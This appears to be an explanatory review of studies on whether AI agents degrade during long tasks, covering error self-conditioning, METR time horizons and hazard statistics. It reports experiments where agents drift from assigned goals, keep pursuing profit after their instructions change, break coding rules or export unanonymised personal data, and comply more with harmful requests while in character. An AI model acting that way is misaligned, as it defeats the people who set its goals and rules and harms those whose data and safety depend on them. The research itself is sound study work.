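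Errors in the history lowered the accuracy of ordinary Gemma 3 models even when Sinha and colleagues asked them to think step by step. Asking the Gemma models to check their previous total each turn helped early on, but the checking used up their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited from the same instruction, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

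Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers correctly at least 80% of the time. If each addition carried the same risk of error, that would be about one mistake in 10,000 additions.

Earlier mistakes on the same problem can still mislead a reasoning model. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two failed attempts at it, and told them to check each attempt before writing a new solution. On difficult competition problems, Qwen3-32B scored 65% with no failed attempts, 41% with one and 30% with two. GPT-5's score fell much less, from 89% to 88% and then 86%.

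Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. Cheng and colleagues also used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because the structure of any two solutions can be compared. Solutions the models wrote after seeing the failed attempt resembled it more than those they wrote without seeing it did, so the models were apparently reusing parts of its reasoning.

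The two findings are compatible. In the running-total task, a model can work out the answer without relying on its old totals. Cheng and colleagues' models had to study the failed attempt, and an attempt at the same problem offers far more to copy than old totals do. An agent repairing a program is often in a similar position to Cheng and colleagues' models, because it has to read its last failed repair to decide what to try next.

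*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by giving them up to ten attempts to correct a program, with feedback on what had gone wrong. Showing the models all their previous attempts did not help them recover more often, and on the harder set of problems it lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 percentage points. In the runs that never recovered, the model produced the same wrong program ten times in about 38% of cases when it saw only the feedback, and in about 49% when it also saw its full history.

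### Mistakes that follow mistakes

Mistakes also cluster when agents do realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. When agents operated a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

These figures don't prove that the first mistake caused the second. A difficult stretch of a task would produce several mistakes in a row even if the agent had no memory of them, and a step may be wrong only because it builds on an earlier wrong step. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence of causation because they changed only the errors.

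Even if one mistake did cause the next, this would not look like fatigue for long. Suppose the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the last step was right. A software agent that starts well has an error rate of 3.0%, and the rate settles at e, where:

e = 0.030(1 − e) + 0.404e

This gives e = 0.048, which the agent nearly reaches within about four steps. For computer use, the rate would settle at about 11%. The agent gets worse quickly at first and then levels off, whereas fatigue should keep building up. For the decline to last longer, older mistakes would also have to matter, as they did in the edited histories.

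Studies of failed runs also find that the mistakes that lead to failure tend to come early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to trace 95 failures by teams of agents to their origin. The mistake that caused the failure typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The method favours early mistakes, because Claude had to look for the earliest one that led to the failure. Even so, mistakes made that early are hard to attribute to tiredness.

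### Nine models and four tasks

In September 2026, Mittal tested more kinds of task. Nine models completed 10,664 runs of between 2 and 32 steps. Besides following a hidden chain of nodes, the models tracked several account balances, followed a variable as its value changed, and applied a series of edits to a short text.

Accuracy per step may have dropped from 0.58 to 0.44 within long runs partly because mistakes carry forward. In the text-editing task, one wrong edit makes every later version of the text wrong, even if the model applies the remaining edits correctly. Success also fell more steeply on that task than on the balance and variable tasks. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each update against the model's previous answer.

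Mittal describes the collapse on the hidden-chain task as the study's most important practical result:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
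| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

All nine models are small or old. Mittal calls them widely deployed, but the leading companies had released several newer generations by September 2026, so these results don't show how current agents behave over 16 steps.

The results also don't fully support Mittal's description of them. Mittal writes that eight of the nine models score at or near the maximum on the two-step task, but only seven score above 20%. The scores also don't all fall steadily towards zero. Qwen2.5 7B scores higher at 16 steps than at four, though this may be chance, since every score is a multiple of one-fifteenth and so probably comes from 15 runs.

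Mittal reports that the models' average accuracy per step was 0.61 and projects from this that agents would complete 42% of eight-step tasks and 24% of hundred-step tasks. Raising 0.61 to the power of the number of steps (p^t) gives only 2% for eight steps and practically zero for a hundred. A figure like 42% could come from calculating success separately for each model and task and then averaging the results. If half the models never made a mistake and the other half got 22% of steps right, average accuracy would be 0.61 and half the models would still finish a task of any length, so the average would be a poor guide to any particular model.

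The hidden-chain scores contain better evidence that p falls. Qwen2.5 72B completed 87% of eight-step chains. At a constant error rate, it should have completed 0.87², or about 76%, of chains twice as long, but it completed 13%. Llama 3.3 70B completed 67% of the eight-step chains and should have completed about 45% of the longer ones, but it completed none. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few runs, but drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance. They may have a cause other than worse judgment, since Mittal found that in 21% of runs the agent produced at least one action that the software could not read, and that this became more common in longer tasks.

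### Why cutting the history helped in one study and hurt in another

If a model's old mistakes cause new ones, removing earlier turns from its context should help. Sinha and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 12B by keeping only its most recent turns in context. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model's total stayed correct.

Mittal found the opposite on the balance, variable and text-editing tasks. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about a third with the full history and by half with a shortened one. In the padded version, the agent received all the operations in one message, and success fell at about the same rate as with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

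That conclusion is too strong, because shortening the history also changed its contents. In the running-total task, the model needs only the last total and the next number, so older turns can only mislead it, and cutting them probably removed errors. But an agent that keeps several account balances may need one it last updated 20 turns ago. Mittal's software passed a record of the current state from turn to turn, but cutting the history probably still removed useful working notes. If the record was wrong or incomplete, the agent no longer had the earlier messages it needed to correct it.

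Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested the effect of notes that are always correct. Three older models kept track of budgets, stock and similar quantities over 100-turn conversations, answering a question at every turn. With the full history, they got about 60% of the first five answers right, but only about 10% of those after turn 20. In another version, a short summary of the current state, calculated exactly by a separate program, replaced the earlier conversation at each turn. This raised average accuracy over the whole conversation by 52 to 59 percentage points.

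The summary shortened the context, removed the model's mistakes and supplied the correct state all at once, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered most, as Şenol acknowledges. Şenol's other experiment better isolates the effect of the model's own replies. Şenol gave models maths problems in pieces and either kept or removed their earlier replies, leaving the user's messages in place. GPT-4o mini solved 69% of the problems when its replies were kept and 90% when they were removed. For Mistral 7B the figures were 6% and 35%, partly because it kept asking for more information after it had received everything.

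Reminding a model of the correct state can help even when its mistakes remain in view. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process and number 400 records without reasoning. At some point after step 100, Serval edited one of the model's earlier replies to make its count ten too high. Without reminders, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs, although the wrong number was still in its history.

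An agent's notes therefore matter as much as the length of its history. A fresh start should help if the notes describe the work correctly, but may do harm if they leave out something the agent needs or contain an earlier mistake.

### Later steps and longer tasks

In Serval's experiment, the model was steady at some parts of the job. Left alone, it numbered the records for 8,000 steps without a mistake. This is consistent with the decline that Sinha and colleagues found, because their task, looking up a value and adding it to a total, is much harder than adding one to the last number. Serval's model also had to add two numbers from each record. Its error rate on these sums stayed below half a percent throughout, although the data do not rule out a small increase.

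The model did get worse at one part of the job, noticing when a record's code had appeared before. Its error rate on this rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The rise seems to come from the task getting harder rather than from fatigue. A code can reappear after 300 records only late in a run, and such repeats were harder to catch. Repeats from 5 or 40 records earlier occurred in both halves, and the model missed no more of them in the second half. It did wrongly flag more new codes as repeats, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse them with.

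Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, compared the same steps in tasks of different lengths. The model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. Each 24-step task consists of the first 24 steps of a 48-step task.

In one test, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, tried 100 such problems eight times at each length. Among runs that were correct through step 18, the model made a mistake in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of the short runs and 13.4% of the long ones. It had completed the same 18 steps in both cases, so the number of steps completed cannot explain the difference.

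Most of the difference came from the longer lists, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the difference, and asking for more steps also seemed to matter.

Zhao found that mistakes built up faster in the second half of the long tasks, at least on some problems. But when the model received the second half as a separate task, with the correct starting number, its error rate returned to roughly the level of a short task. Such a recovery after a break would suggest that a person had been tired, but the model's could have come from the shorter lists, the corrected number, or the removal of its reasoning about the first half from its context.

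### Counting until the count is lost

The closest parallel to a spent resource comes from an even simpler task, counting letters. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) showed 126 language model versions a row of identical letters separated by commas and asked them to count the letters without using tools. Each model started with rows of around 32 letters and moved on to longer rows as long as its average error stayed below 5%.

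The models counted accurately until the rows reached some length, then failed abruptly. Past that length they mostly guessed round numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, gave answers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000 even when the true number was far away. If the errors came from small, independent slips, the answers should have drifted gradually further from the truth as the rows got longer.

Dai and Fan examined the internal activity of one open model, Gemma 3 27B, which made its first mistake at 27 letters and then began repeating answers such as 60 and 100. While the model was counting correctly, they could read the count from a pattern in that activity. The pattern broke down at the same length as the answers did. They conclude that the model counts with a limited set of internal states, much as a child counts on its fingers, and guesses once it has used them all. They found a similar pattern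 in a Qwen model but could not examine the commercial models this way.

Two more of Dai and Fan's results resemble claims about human willpower. Reasoning versions of models often produced several times as much text as non-reasoning versions but could count little further, and sometimes less far. GPT-5.4 mini also made more counting mistakes when it had to answer a reasoning or coding question at the same time than when the extra text was irrelevant code of the same length. They take this to mean that the two tasks compete for the same limited resource.

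Dai and Fan's models had to do both jobs at once, so the experiment shows a limit on how much a model can handle at a time. Ego depletion would require counting to leave a model weaker afterwards, which the experiment does not show.

Rest makes no difference to a limit of this kind. The model fails on a long row the first time it is given one, before it has done any work that could tire it. It also doesn't need to recover before the next row, because each new prompt makes the full set of internal states available again.

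Writing down the count does help. Serval's model recorded its count at every step and reached 400 without a mistake, though it was smaller than the model that lost count at 27. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a model that can read the last number it wrote only has to add one to it.

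## Statistics on whether failure becomes more likely as tasks lengthen

Single steps are easy to score in tasks with running totals or rows of letters, but people mostly use agents for longer and more varied work, such as repairing software. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has published the results of tens of thousands of attempts at software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Several researchers have used these results to estimate whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as a task goes on.

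### What a time horizon measures

METR sums up each model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

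p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

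A 27-hour horizon refers to human working time, not to how long an agent worked. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, partly because they take fewer actions. For example, an agent may write a program in one go that a person would build up over an afternoon. If agents did tire, we would expect it to depend on how much they had done, which human working time measures poorly.

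METR also leaves out the kind of work that would test fatigue most directly. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or agents could split them up. A long horizon therefore doesn't show whether one agent could work through all 1,000 without getting worse.

The horizons are rough estimates. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes how fast they grow.

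### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. A fatigued worker's hazard rate should rise during a task.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant over a task, with time measured by how long a human would take. The success rate would then fall with task length like radioactive decay, and the time horizon would be the agent's half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. This is the same calculation as for a constant error rate per step, with minutes in place of steps.

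The proposal fitted METR's early data fairly well. It predicts that the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time is 0.32 times its half-life, the length it completes 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, those lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which was within the margin of error.

People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Ord writes that a constant hazard would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the length doubles. Under a constant hazard, each doubling squares the success rate. The correct prediction is therefore 0.4%, so people differed from the model even more than Ord's figures suggest.

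The Weibull model allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

S(t) is the chance of getting through a task of length t without failing, and λ sets the timescale. The exponent k determines how the hazard, the chance that a run still going will fail in the next minute, changes as the run continues. The hazard rises when k is above 1, as it does for a tyre that wears out, stays constant when k equals 1, and falls when k is below 1.

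In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted this model to METR's data and estimated k to be below 1 for every AI model. According to Zhao, the estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, mainly because the estimate for every AI model was significantly below 1.

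For a worker who completes half of all 60-minute tasks, the formula simplifies to S(t) = 0.5^((t/60)^k). If k = 0.6, that worker completes about 20% of 240-minute tasks, since (240/60)^0.6 is about 2.3 and 0.5^2.3 is about 20%.

| Value of k | 6-minute tasks | 60-minute tasks | 240-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.6 (many agents) | 84% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 31% |

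If two groups each succeed half the time at the same task length, the group with the lower k does better on longer tasks and worse on shorter ones. The estimate for people, k = 0.37, also fits the figures that puzzled Ord. If people complete half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, it predicts that they will complete 22% of 12-hour tasks.

Hamilton's estimates don't establish that agents are free of anything like fatigue, because METR's data record only whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong. To estimate the hazard in the second hour, Hamilton had to compare success on one-hour tasks with success on other tasks that take two hours.

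### How mixing easy and hard tasks hides a rising hazard

Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and that the agent gets worse during both kinds. On easy tasks, its risk of failing is 1% in the first hour and rises by one percentage point an hour. On hard tasks, it is 50% in the first hour and rises by ten points an hour. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows what a researcher who pooled the tasks would find:

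| Hour | Risk on easy tasks | Risk on hard tasks | Success on all tasks of this length | Apparent risk in this hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 2% | 60% | 58.5% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 3% | 70% | 50.1% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 4% | 80% | 45.8% | 8.6% |

The agent completes 99% of easy one-hour tasks and 50% of hard ones, or 74.5% overall. It completes 97% of easy two-hour tasks and 20% of hard ones, or 58.5% overall. The apparent risk of failing in the second hour is therefore 1 − 58.5/74.5, or 21.5%. The agent's real risk rises on every task, but by the fourth hour the apparent risk has fallen by two-thirds, because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks and the ones that remain are mostly easy.

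Zhao proves a more general version, in which all tasks share the same k but a hidden multiplier makes the hazard higher on some than on others. If the pooled data give k = 0.6, the true value could be 0.6 or anything higher, including 1 or 2. Hamilton's estimates therefore set only a minimum for k within a task and cannot rule out that agents wear out. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to the 2025 proposal, which said that pooling tasks with different constant hazards would produce a falling hazard.

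METR's tasks do seem to be this mixed. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compared repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. According to Zhao, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* allows some tasks to be harder than their length suggests, and Zhao reports that this changes estimates of the 80% horizon by a factor of about ten.

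Mixing could also explain part of the gap between people and agents. METR fits a separate curve for each AI model, but the human curve combines people of different abilities as well as tasks of different difficulty, and more mixing lowers the estimate of k. Ord is intrigued by the possibility that people recover from mistakes better than agents do, but a k of 0.37 doesn't establish that.

Errors in the task lengths bias the estimate in the same direction. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Some tasks in the two-hour group may actually take one hour and others five. Grouping shorter and longer tasks together in this way makes success appear to fall more gradually with length than it does.

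### A different curve fits about as well

The estimate of k also depends on using the Weibull model, and METR's logistic curve fits the data about equally well. METR fitted each curve with one family of similar tasks left out, then used it to predict the results on those tasks. The two curves had similar errors. Ord, summarising Hamilton's comparison, writes that the logistic curve fitted slightly better.

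In survival terms, the logistic curve implies a hazard of

(β/h)(t/h)^(β−1) / (1 + (t/h)^β)

For tasks much longer than the time horizon, the hazard is approximately β/t, which falls as t grows for any value of β. A fitted logistic curve will therefore show a falling hazard on very long tasks regardless of the data.

When β is 1 and the horizon is 60 minutes, the logistic curve predicts 20% success on 240-minute tasks, the same as the Weibull model with k = 0.6. The curves differ much more at high success rates. The logistic curve predicts 99% success on tasks that take a person 36 seconds, while the Weibull model predicts it only on tasks that take about three seconds. In Hamilton's fits to real data, the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic one. METR's tasks can't show which estimate is closer, since measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different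 tasks in each range of lengths.

### Longer tasks may be harder from the start

Difficulty can also make an agent appear to wear out when it doesn't. Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. If the first hour of a two-hour task is just like a one-hour task, the agent gets through that hour 80% of the time and, when it does, gets through the second 62.5% of the time, so it seems to get worse.

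But two-hour tasks might involve harder work throughout. The agent might then get through each hour 71% of the time, with no decline. Or it might get through only 55% of first hours and then 91% of second hours, because most of its failures come from misunderstanding the task at the start. In all three cases, the agent would complete half of its two-hour tasks, and METR's records would look the same.

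The first interpretation relies on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the opening part of a long task is as hard as a short task of that length. Zhao proves that if making a task longer never raises an agent's chance of completing it, final results alone cannot show whether the assumption is true. The assumption was false in Zhao's experiment with chains of sums, where models made more mistakes on the same steps when those steps were part of a longer task.

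There is little reason to expect it to hold for METR's tasks either. METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model. Time horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because models are bad at seeing what is on the screen. If the longest tasks require more of what a model is bad at, its success rate will fall steeply with task length even if it works as well in the last hour as in the first.

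### Using repeated attempts to correct for mixing

METR has agents attempt each task several times, and Zhao used this to correct for the mixture of easy and hard tasks. Two attempts at the same task face the same difficulty, so researchers can see how much tasks differ by checking how often both attempts succeed. In Zhao's model, if the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, then:

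P(both attempts succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If the hazard is constant (k = 1), an agent should succeed on both of two one-hour attempts about as often as it succeeds on a single two-hour attempt, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard rises during a task, the two-hour attempt is riskier. For k = 2, succeeding on both one-hour attempts would be as likely as succeeding on a single attempt of about 1.4 hours.

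Zhao applied this method to METR's newer data and reached the opposite conclusion. The median estimate of k across 20 models was about 1.5. For nine of the ten models with the longest horizons, the 95% interval was entirely above 1, which would mean that the risk of failure at any given moment rises as a task goes on. An anonymous paper that Zhao cites also found values above 1 after correcting for differences between tasks.

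However, this is not good evidence that agents wear out. The result was much weaker on the tasks METR had timed people doing, where none of the ten intervals excluded a constant hazard. If two attempts launched together share a technical fault, they will fail together, and the method would wrongly count this as a difference between tasks. Most importantly, the correction relies on the prefix assumption. If longer tasks are harder from the start, the method will overestimate k, whereas the uncorrected method underestimates it when tasks are mixed.

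### Following the same run

A better approach is to follow individual agents and record when something changes. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) did this by adapting the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for a larger reward. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one point and end the run, or keep waiting for two points at the end. The choice is the same at every step, whereas METR's longer tasks are different tasks from its shorter ones.

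Across 84,540 runs of eight older or smaller models, about one agent in six gave in. The timing varied by model, and GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B tended to give in early. Exhaustion, boredom or accumulated effort was the main reason in 10.6% of all explanations for giving in, but in 19.7% of those from the last six steps.

Those explanations sound like fatigue, but they also changed with the character the model played. Agents playing children gave impulse or craving as the reason 53.8% of the time, compared with 18.7% for agents playing older people. Like the model that complained about copying repeated words, these agents may only have been echoing what people write in similar situations. The experiment also measures persistence more than judgment, because taking the smaller reward isn't necessarily a mistake.

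*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) used a method from epidemiology and followed 200 agents through a series of tasks. With each further task, the odds that an agent opened extra files in its own folder fell by 12%, which would compound to about 72% over ten tasks. The odds that an agent looked for things outside its folder did not change, although a general loss of effort should have lowered both. The agents may instead have stopped opening files that had not been useful before.

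Zhao's experiment allows a more direct test of accuracy, using only runs of the same length. If the hazard on a problem does not rise, the chance of getting all 48 steps right should be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. For instance, an agent that gets the first 24 right 90% of the time should get all 48 right at least 81% of the time. On average, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 50 to 63 percentage points below this minimum. On 96-step problems, gpt-oss-20b fell short by 13 points.

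The hazard therefore rose within at least some of the runs, regardless of the results of comparing different tasks. But the long lists or the model's own earlier reasoning, rather than fatigue, could have caused the rise in this experiment.

Researchers could run a similar test on realistic work by having an agent repair 40 unrelated faults of similar difficulty in one session, with each repair scored separately. The order would be random in each session, so over many sessions the early and late faults would be the same on average, and any drop in success would have to come from their position. Some sessions could stop after 20 repairs. Agents would not know in advance how long their session would be, so the first 20 repairs would take place under the same conditions in both the short and long sessions.

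If success fell, the researchers could give a fresh agent a copy of the partly repaired program from halfway through the task, with the same remaining list. If the fresh agent did better, something in the original agent's context was probably responsible; if not, the likely cause would be the state of the program. The researchers could then start a third agent with irrelevant text as long as the original agent's context, to see how much of the loss came from length alone.

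## Experiments on agents' goals, rule-following and attitudes during long or tedious work

Decision fatigue is supposed to affect judgment, so that a tired judge refuses parole because refusing is easier, even if she can still read the file well. For AI agents, the nearest equivalents are experiments on whether they keep to their goals and rules as a session goes on, and whether tedious work changes the attitudes they express.

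### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the objective its user set. In a technical report, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested four models as managers of a simulated investment fund over 30 trading quarters. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of rival funds that were doing better, but no message directly told it to change its goal.

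The researchers measured how much of its budget the agent put into stocks that served its goal. The score was the drop in that share compared with a run without pressure, so an agent whose share fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. Every model drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. When the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was to cut emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37.

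Adding two sentences to the prompt, telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift. A firmer instruction at the start would probably not have made so much difference if 30 quarters of work had worn the agents down. They may instead have read the original goal as leaving room for the stakeholders' wishes.

Drift was harder to prevent in another version, where the agent first pursued profit as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions, then had to notice that this phase was over and switch. Agents drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost entirely to its goal even after 64, when the context held over 90,000 tokens.

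The agents failed mainly by keeping high-emission stocks they should have sold, not by buying new ones. This looks like the drift towards defaults that decision fatigue predicts, since keeping a stock takes no action. But the agents had held those stocks for many quarters, so they may have been continuing the pattern in their context.

### Handing the work to a fresh model

Arike and colleagues tested whether the drift came from the length of the context or from the agent imitating earlier behavior in it. They replaced the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Nearly all the drift scores fell substantially, so length alone explains little of the drift. This doesn't rule out fatigue, because the replacement also removed the work the agent did in that phase.

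In a second test, Arike and colleagues kept the messages to the agent but replaced all its replies with nonsense. The agents drifted more as the number of nonsense replies grew, even though they had done no work. But an agent that copied the nonsense could not buy any stocks, so it scored as drifting whatever its goal was. The test shows that models imitate the replies in their context, but not that they pick up a goal this way. The researchers call it only suggestive evidence.

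In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a better test with newer models. They used the same simulation with a strict prompt and scored drift from the agent's current investments, so an agent that corrected itself could return to a score of zero. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure.

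The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

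Qwen3-235B kept to its goal through 30 quarters of its own work but drifted from it when it inherited another model's bad decisions. If fatigue caused the drift, handing the work to a new model should stop it, because the new model has done none of the work, much like the Swedish nurses who had just started their afternoon shift. The model's drift is close to self-conditioning, except that the earlier mistakes were in investments rather than sums.

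A history of pursuing one goal could also outweigh a new instruction. The researchers had the models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT-5 and Gemini models switched at once.

Some apparent drift probably came from misunderstanding the prompt. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini recovered consistently only when the prompt explicitly said that its budget included the stocks it already held. In the hardest version, which came after 32 quarters with a temporary goal, most models spent new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

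Menon and colleagues also had agents manage the queue in a simulated emergency room. The agents had to put insured patients first, while patients died and administrators urged them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed the rule over 45 steps, and most returned to it after inheriting a queue from an agent that had drifted from it. But drifting here means treating the sickest patients first, which many doctors would call better judgment. The score measures obedience, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean an agent is making worse decisions.

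### Rules that agents break while coding

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, by Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment closer to ordinary work. An agent received 12 programming requests and had a rule in its system prompt. In some runs, the code contained comments against following the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning from external auditors. The requests came in random order, so the later ones were no harder on average.

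One rule required agents to speed up a payment program by relying on an earlier identity check instead of repeating it before sensitive operations. The comments were in favour of repeating it. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. Another rule required agents to write passwords directly into the code for convenience, and both GPT-5 mini and Haiku broke this rule more often as the session went on. When the rules favoured security and the comments favoured speed or convenience, agents mostly followed the rules.

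GPT-5 mini added a security check that its instructions told it to leave out, whereas a tired worker might be expected to start skipping such checks. This drift fits a model returning to values that its developers trained into it, with each new comment giving it another reason to do so. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way on privacy, exporting personal records without anonymising them after comments that the full data was more useful.

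GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 did show a pattern that resembles fatigue. Even without any comments, they broke the password rule more often later in the session. Another model searched the records for deliberate violations and found none that matched these, so the agents may have lost track of the rule. Repeating the rule just before a late request would help show whether that was the cause.

### Instructions that fade, and how far they fade

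Attention dilution could also weaken the influence of a system prompt as a conversation grows. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), earlier research found that a model departed significantly from its instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and proposed attention dilution as the explanation. Eight rounds is very little work, but the effect also appears in much longer conversations.

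Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play characters such as Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*, through conversations of more than 100 rounds. They asked the models the same test questions at ten points in each conversation. Over time, the models played their characters less faithfully and behaved more like models given no character. All the conversations fit well within the models' context windows.

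The characters faded faster when users asked for ordinary things, such as a shortbread recipe, than when they interviewed the character. The subject of the conversation mattered more than it should have if the number of rounds were wearing the models out. Models playing a character were at first more willing than usual to answer harmful requests, but they refused more of them as they returned to their default behaviour.

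In the conversations about ordinary tasks, the models' answers to general instructions eventually got worse, even when the models had no character to play. This is closer to what fatigue would look like. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the many changes of subject distracted the models. They could test this with equally long conversations that keep to one subject.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) used an internal measure of how closely three open models kept to the role of an assistant. The models drifted from that role most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and generally stayed stable in conversations about coding.

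Results differ in real coding sessions, which can be far longer. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions from people who use coding agents. At several points in each session, they copied it and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, which left the original session undisturbed. In a new conversation, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after a long coding session it might choose Python and explain why.

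The researchers compared each answer with one that followed equally long meaningless filler. Another model scored from 0 to 3 how much each answer sounded like a typical assistant. Using one session of 9,643 steps, the researchers found that scores dropped by at least 0.30 points in 17 of 23 models.

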